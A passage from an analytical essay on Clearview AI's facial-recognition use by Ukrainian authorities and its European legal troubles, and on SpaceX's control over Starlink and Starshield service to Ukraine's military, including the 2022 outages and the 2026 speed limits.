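Some 400 Ukrainian investigators were using Clearview's tool for tasks that included building war-crimes cases and telling families in Russia that their children had died, according to The Record's *At war with facial recognition*. The Record also reported that the IT Army of Ukraine, a group of volunteer hackers, appeared to use it.

The Geneva Conventions require an army to record details that could help identify enemy dead, send these to the other side through official channels, and treat the remains with respect. The objection is to contacting the families afterwards. A mother who gets a message from the enemy, perhaps with a picture of her son's body, may reasonably feel that someone is using his death to pressure her, and if the match is wrong, her son may still be alive.

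Ukraine's defence is that Russia was hiding its losses, so families who waited for official news might never get any. This is a strong argument for publishing names but a weaker one for contacting families directly, because a searchable website lets relatives decide whether to look. Tymchenko also claimed a military effect, saying that Russian soldiers began wearing masks even in summer because they knew Ukraine could identify them. If he is right, the tool worried the soldiers, but their masks also made it less useful.

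Biometric Update reported signs that Ukraine has also used facial recognition on captured soldiers. Under the Third Geneva Convention, a prisoner has to give only his name, rank, date of birth and service number, and his captors must protect him from "public curiosity". A face search could also lead them to his friends, family and home town. The convention dates from 1949 and does not mention such searches. Using one to check whether a prisoner is a war-crimes suspect is easier to justify than publishing the results. Ton-That said he opposed any use that would breach the Geneva Conventions, but the company's advice is no substitute for rules that bind the people who run the searches.

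### After the war

Tetiana Avdieieva, a human-rights lawyer at Digital Security Lab Ukraine, worries that the authorities will keep using Clearview in peacetime and could turn it against activists. She and other critics told Bergengruen that Ukraine's privacy laws were outdated, and that officials were reluctant to explain how they used the tool or how long they stored the data. Russian forces might also gain access to the tool. Juan Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, called wartime use a slippery slope because governments can always point to a remaining threat and end up in "a never-ending war".

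Andrii Kulalayev, who ran the State Bureau of Investigation's IT department, called Clearview "an integral part of our work", and Fedorov suggested extending it to customs and banking. Ton-That argued that Clearview was not a technology of total surveillance, because people used it to investigate events that had already happened. This is true of many criminal cases, but not of the checkpoint searches he described in the same interview.

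Avdieieva's concern is persuasive because several of the peacetime uses had already begun. A tool that can identify a militia member from a photograph can also identify a protester. The officials are right that it helps solve crimes, but that is a reason to regulate it, for instance by requiring approval for each search and a log that an outside body can inspect. Clearview's plans make such rules more urgent. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, September 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

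### Fines and court cases in Europe

Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have found that Clearview broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by collecting the data of millions of Europeans. Their fines total nearly €100 million, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The Dutch fine was €30.5 million. Austria's regulator also ruled that the company had acted illegally.

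Clearview has neither challenged nor obeyed these decisions, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, and European authorities have found no way to enforce them against a US-based company. In October 2025 noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where prosecutors can pursue a company's managers as well as the company. If the case succeeds, executives could face prison, especially if they travel to Europe.

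Ukraine wants to join the EU, and Ukrainian civil-society groups told Bergengruen that using Clearview could harm its chances. The fines are for Clearview's collection of the photographs and don't cover Ukraine's searches. But as a member Ukraine would have to follow EU privacy law, and it would be awkward for its police to depend on a database that other members consider illegal.

Britain is the exception because Clearview appealed there. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, fined the company £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. A lower tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no power to do so, but the Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. It found that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign police and governments did not exempt the company from British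 law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment had appeared by early December. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's arguments that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview also argues that British law does not cover its services to foreign states. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the reply from Privacy International, a charity that intervened in the case, that only governments can claim that kind of protection.

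This last argument could affect customers like Ukraine. If it succeeds, a private company could collect images of British people's faces for a foreign government's security work without following British privacy law. Clearview can still contest the fine itself before the lower tribunal if the argument fails.

### Clearview and Ukraine since 2023

Ton-That, who had built the relationship with Ukraine, stepped down as chief executive in December 2024. Hal Lambert and Richard Schwartz became joint chief executives in early 2025, as Reuters reported, and that April shareholders voted Ton-That off the board. Lambert said the company was going "in a different direction", which meant seeking contracts with the Trump administration, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI removes founder from board*.

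It is unclear whether Ukraine still uses Clearview. After Fedorov became defence minister, The Spectator Australia listed it among Ukraine's technology suppliers but gave no recent example of its use. Continued use seems likely because the agencies were using it routinely by late 2023, but the detailed public evidence is three years old.

Ukraine has since created its own photo-search system, Likon. Only the National Police may use it, under rules that came into force on 26 June 2026, according to Focus's *В Украине запустят поиск людей по фото* (2026). Likon searches government registers and other databases for suspects, missing people, unidentified bodies and people without documents. Under the rules, a match cannot be the sole basis for a legal decision, and officers must verify it. The system records who made each search and when, and does not keep the uploaded photographs.

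These rules address some of the critics' concerns, although a log protects people only if someone independent reviews it. The rules do not mention Clearview, so they may not cover officers' Clearview searches. Likon could replace Clearview for many ordinary police searches inside Ukraine, but it is less likely to do so for identifying Russian soldiers, because few of them will be in Ukrainian government registers.

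## Starlink: who decides how a military may use a private network

Ukraine has built systems that could take over some of the work of Palantir and Clearview, but it has no real alternative to Starlink, according to Cook's *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (2026). SpaceX, the American rocket company run by Elon Musk, operates the service through thousands of satellites in low orbit. A flat dish, called a terminal, exchanges data with a satellite overhead, which passes it to a ground station connected to the internet, so an army can stay online after shelling has destroyed phone masts and cables.

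Ukrainian units use Starlink to send live drone video to command posts, where artillery officers see where shells land and correct the aim. Cook notes that most military use is for communications and data rather than for guiding strikes. But some drones carry a Starlink terminal, so the operator can see through the drone's camera and steer it far beyond ordinary radio range. Ukraine's "Middle Strike" drones, which attack Russian supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front, rely on Starshield, SpaceX's government and military version of Starlink, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*.

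SpaceX needs a terminal's location and account to provide service, so it can refuse service in a chosen area, to one terminal, or to every terminal on an account. It can also calculate a terminal's speed and cut the connection above a set limit, which affects a drone but not a dish on a roof. The company can do all of this remotely, without the consent of the soldiers using the terminals.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

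SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine within hours of a public appeal from Fedorov on 26 February 2022. Disputes over its military use began that autumn, when Ukraine went on the offensive.

Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that there was no coverage to turn off. By his account, he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol, the fleet's base, because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected himself, saying the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea but it did not. Musk later added that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have switched the service on if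 the president had ordered it.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that in a different incident, in late September 2022, Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region as Ukrainian troops advanced in the south. According to people familiar with the order, at least a hundred terminals lost service. Troops lost contact with each other, reconnaissance drones lost their links and artillery units struggled to aim. One source said Musk feared that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. A SpaceX spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate, without saying what was wrong, and pointed to an earlier company statement that Starlink was fully committed to serving Ukraine.

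Isaacson's correction does not settle the Kherson case. By the corrected account, Musk declined to extend service to Crimea, and the law gave him a reason. If Reuters is right, he withdrew service that soldiers were using in battle in Kherson, and no government is known to have asked him to. That would be an early example of a firm's aims diverging from a government's, which Konaev had asked about. The military effect is less certain. A Ukrainian officer told Reuters that the outage caused an attempt to encircle Russian troops to fail, but Ukraine recaptured the area within weeks, and an encirclement can fail for many reasons.

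### The weapons clause

On 8 February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that Ukraine had used Starlink in ways that were "unintentional and not part of any agreement". She accepted that soldiers used it to communicate, but said that SpaceX had never meant it for offensive purposes and had taken steps, which she did not describe, to limit its use with drones.

Ukraine answered that it was defending itself. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, said companies had to choose between Ukraine's right to freedom and Russia's supposed right to kill and seize land.

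SpaceX's terms of service at the time described Starlink as "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry". This weakens Ukraine's answer, because the wording also covers defensive weapons, such as a drone that shoots down other drones over a city. But the phrase describes the product's purpose and does not forbid a use, and SpaceX had spent a year serving an army that it knew was fighting. It is also hard to say what counts as part of a weapon. A dish that carries drone video to an artillery battery is not part of the gun, but the gunners may be unable to hit their targets without it.

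### The Pentagon becomes the customer

In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Ukraine's Starlink service, which it put at nearly $400 million for the next year, CNN reported. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink for Ukraine but kept the terms secret. From late 2024 it also gave Ukrainian forces access to Starshield. In the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026), a congressional aide said Starshield was created partly because of concern in Congress about Musk's control of Starlink.

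Russian forces had meanwhile obtained Starlink terminals and begun mounting them on attack drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a whitelist that allowed only terminals approved by the Ukrainian authorities to work in the country. SpaceX also made commercial terminals lose their connection above a set speed. Ukraine had asked for help against Russian use, and in this case the company's control over the network worked in Ukraine's favour. Later reports described a breach of the whitelist, which can confirm that a terminal is approved but not who is holding it.

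### The speed limit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a communications specialist who advises Zelensky, reported that Starshield terminals now worked only at speeds up to 100 mph (about 160 km/h). He said that Ukraine's forces had received no warning and that the limit had disrupted some missions (The Insider, *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*, 2026).

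Other early reports gave lower speeds. *Starlink limit hits Ukraine's drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* (Marszałkowski, 2026) mentioned unconfirmed accounts of operators losing contact at 60 to 70 km/h. Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions* reported that links could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h. A drone flying at 120 km/h covers 330 to 670 metres in that time. The limit may have changed during the first days, or the operators may have been describing different faults. By 15 October, a person in the defence ministry had also put the limit at 160 km/h.

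The limit affected both strike drones and interceptors. Slower strike drones give Russian air defences more time to shoot them down. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor held to 160 km/h can still meet it head-on but cannot overtake it from behind. The interceptor has very little chance against the newer jet-powered Shaheds, which are much faster.

In a letter to Musk published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons wrote that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks between 13 and 24 October. This figure shows how badly Ukraine needed its interceptors. Nobody has published how many drones got through because of the limit, and that number would be hard to work out, since Ukraine also uses guns, missiles and jamming against Shaheds.

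Zelensky announced on 24 October that Starlink and Starshield were back to their previous speed.

### Who ordered it

Relations between Kyiv and Washington had soured just before the limit appeared. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, Trump's envoys told Ukrainian officials that the United States was frustrated by their strikes on Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the strikes for high energy prices, which were hurting his party before the November midterm elections. The White House therefore had a motive for the limit, but this does not show that it ordered it.

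Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Ukraine's Starshield service came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but they did not say who in the White House had made the decision or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had called Washington for answers and was also told it was a White House decision. A week later, Ukraine's top diplomat in Washington said neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX had given Kyiv an answer, according to Raufoglu's *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*. Both statements could be true if someone told Kyiv informally but no institution would confirm it.

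A senior US official told Reuters that "no such request was ever made by the president". This leaves open whether an aide made one, a question the White House did not answer. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further on 17 October, saying that no one at the White House had ordered a slowdown and adding, "It sort of happened." Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*. But Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, according to the Associated Press.

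Musk wrote on 15 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits by itself under its terms of service, and Rubio said that decisions about Starlink access rested with SpaceX. Carter (2026), in *Warren warns of 'enormous risk' to US if Musk throttled Starshield*, mentioned reports that Musk had made the decision himself. A letter to the White House published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) repeated that claim, but the footnote links to the Reuters story about a White House order.

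On 24 October Musk wrote separately that Ukraine's military had broken the terms of Starlink's commercial service and "used it for offensive drone strikes to kill people". He said SpaceX had closed "that loophole" the week before. Beskrestnov answered that existing restrictions already prevented Ukraine from using commercial Starlink for medium- or long-range strikes, which would have left SpaceX little to close. Musk did not say which clause Ukraine had broken, and SpaceX may have changed its terms since 2023.

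Musk has acknowledged that SpaceX imposed the October limits on Starlink, but the evidence suggests that the White House ordered those on Starshield. According to Mollman, CNN later reported, citing one source, that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some lawmakers that the White House gave the order. However, all the accounts of this order are anonymous, and some may come from the same person. SpaceX and the Pentagon would also both prefer the White House to be blamed.

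### Two things called Starshield

Part of the disagreement arises because the name "Starshield" refers to two things. The US government has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, including a spy constellation. But Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, pointed out in a letter to Musk that the Starshield service in Ukraine runs on the commercial Starlink satellites (Himes, 2026). The government buys this service under a contract with SpaceX, and Himes argued that using commercial satellites did not entitle the company to make "unilateral changes".

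Musk's description fits the dedicated satellites better than it fits Ukraine's service, which is purchased and runs on satellites the buyer does not own. Even a government that owns a satellite may depend on its maker to run it. SpaceX operates the network that carries Ukraine's traffic, so its staff probably had to put the limit in place, even if a government official ordered it. Hegseth's remark could also be correct if the Pentagon's contract left some of SpaceX's commercial terms in force, but the contract is secret, so outsiders cannot check.

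### Disruption returns in November

On 12 November Zelensky said that Ukrainian units had again recorded Starshield disruptions for several days, along the whole front line and over occupied territory. The speed limit was again about 161 km/h, according to Zoria's *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026). Zelensky called it "systematic" and objected both to its military effect and to where it applied. He said that a limit over occupied land suggested to Russia that the United States might treat that land differently from the rest of Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (2026).

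SpaceX told the news site Axios that this was "false" and denied changing Ukraine's access. Two days later Zelensky said Kyiv had heard that the cause was "some kind of technical issue", which he did not believe. By 27 November he was saying that Starshield worked normally over government-held territory but remained limited over occupied territory, according to h.ua's *Зеленський про роботу Starshield і обмеження* (2026). As a result, Ukraine was often intercepting jet-powered Shaheds too late, after they had reached Ukrainian-held land and could hit power plants. He said Washington had sent "positive signals", but he did not know who had made the political decision. Zelensky was speaking to the BBC, which had asked him about complaints from drone units at the front, according to Хартия'97's *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения Starlink для Украины* (2026).

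A random fault is unlikely to follow the line between two armies, so the pattern he described suggests a deliberate setting, though it does not prove that anyone made a new decision in November. Himes wrote that SpaceX had restored only "some" of the service. If the October limit had never ended over occupied territory, SpaceX could truthfully deny a change while Ukrainian pilots kept losing their links. But Zelensky had announced a full return to normal in October, and in mid-November he said that the disruption had begun five days earlier. SpaceX's records of its network settings would show which account is correct.

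### Congress asks for the records

Four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's independent inspector general to find out whether any US official had ordered, approved or known of the changes. The inspector general declined on 27 October and told them that the Air Force was better placed to answer. A spokeswoman for the inspector general said the office might reconsider if new information appeared. The senators had wanted an independent examination of the Pentagon's conduct, but the Air Force is part of the Pentagon and had already refused to answer questions about the slowdown.

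The 105-member Congressional Ukraine Caucus demanded an explanation on 12 November, according to NV's *Ukraine caucus of 105 U.S. lawmakers presses Trump, SpaceX over Starshield disruptions* (2026). The next day Shaheen and Coons told Musk to preserve SpaceX's contracts, network logs and messages about Ukraine's service. They gave him until 30 November to confirm this in writing and to say who had directed each restriction and under what authority. No reply from SpaceX was public by early December.

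Himes has more leverage because he is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027. On 20 November he wrote that he would find it hard to keep supporting funding for government-owned systems developed by SpaceX until the company answered him. The committee could use the annual intelligence bill to withhold funds until SpaceX or the administration met certain conditions. It is unclear whether he has the votes, and withholding funds could also hurt the government, since American forces and intelligence agencies depend on SpaceX for launches and satellites.

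On 1 December a senior NATO official said that the alliance, too, had yet to determine who was making the decisions (NV, *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine*, 2026). The next day Musk's position was still that he had restricted only Starlink (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, 2026).

### Private control, government control, or both

Bienvenue and colleagues argue that authority is moving from the state to the firm. This fits Kherson well, where one executive made a military decision alone, according to Reuters. October 2026 is a weaker fit because, if Reuters' later sources are right, a government used a company's network to put pressure on an ally, and the company's involvement made the order easier to deny. Starshield was supposed to keep such decisions from resting with one executive by giving the government control, but a government that controls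 the service can also restrict it for political reasons. The government and the company probably both exercised control in October, since Musk says SpaceX decided on its own to restrict Starlink at about the same time.

Defenders of SpaceX can fairly say that a company should have some power to refuse military uses of its network. Sanctions law may limit what it can provide, and it may have good reasons to stay out of an attack that it thinks could start a wider war. Ukraine also benefited from that power when SpaceX shut out Russian terminals. But a right to refuse new uses is easier to defend than a right to cut an existing service without warning, because soldiers' lives may already depend on that service.

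The contract could separate these powers by naming the few officials allowed to order a restriction, requiring the order in writing, and forbidding SpaceX to change the service without such an order except in a technical emergency. It could also require advance notice to Ukraine and a log of who requested and made each change to the network's settings. Shaheen and Coons asked for records of almost exactly this kind. The Pentagon and an outside inspector would need copies of the log too, because otherwise SpaceX would remain the main source of evidence about its own conduct.

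Such terms would reveal who made a decision but might not prevent it. A president could still sign an order to slow Ukraine's drones. Ukraine would also have trouble enforcing the terms, because Starshield's contract is between SpaceX and the US government. Ukraine's best protection is a second network. In October the Finnish satellite company Iceye announced that it would explore satellite communications with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry. By 1 December Ukraine was finding ways around the limits, and its NATO allies wanted their own networks, according to Tucker and Lawrence's *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (2026).
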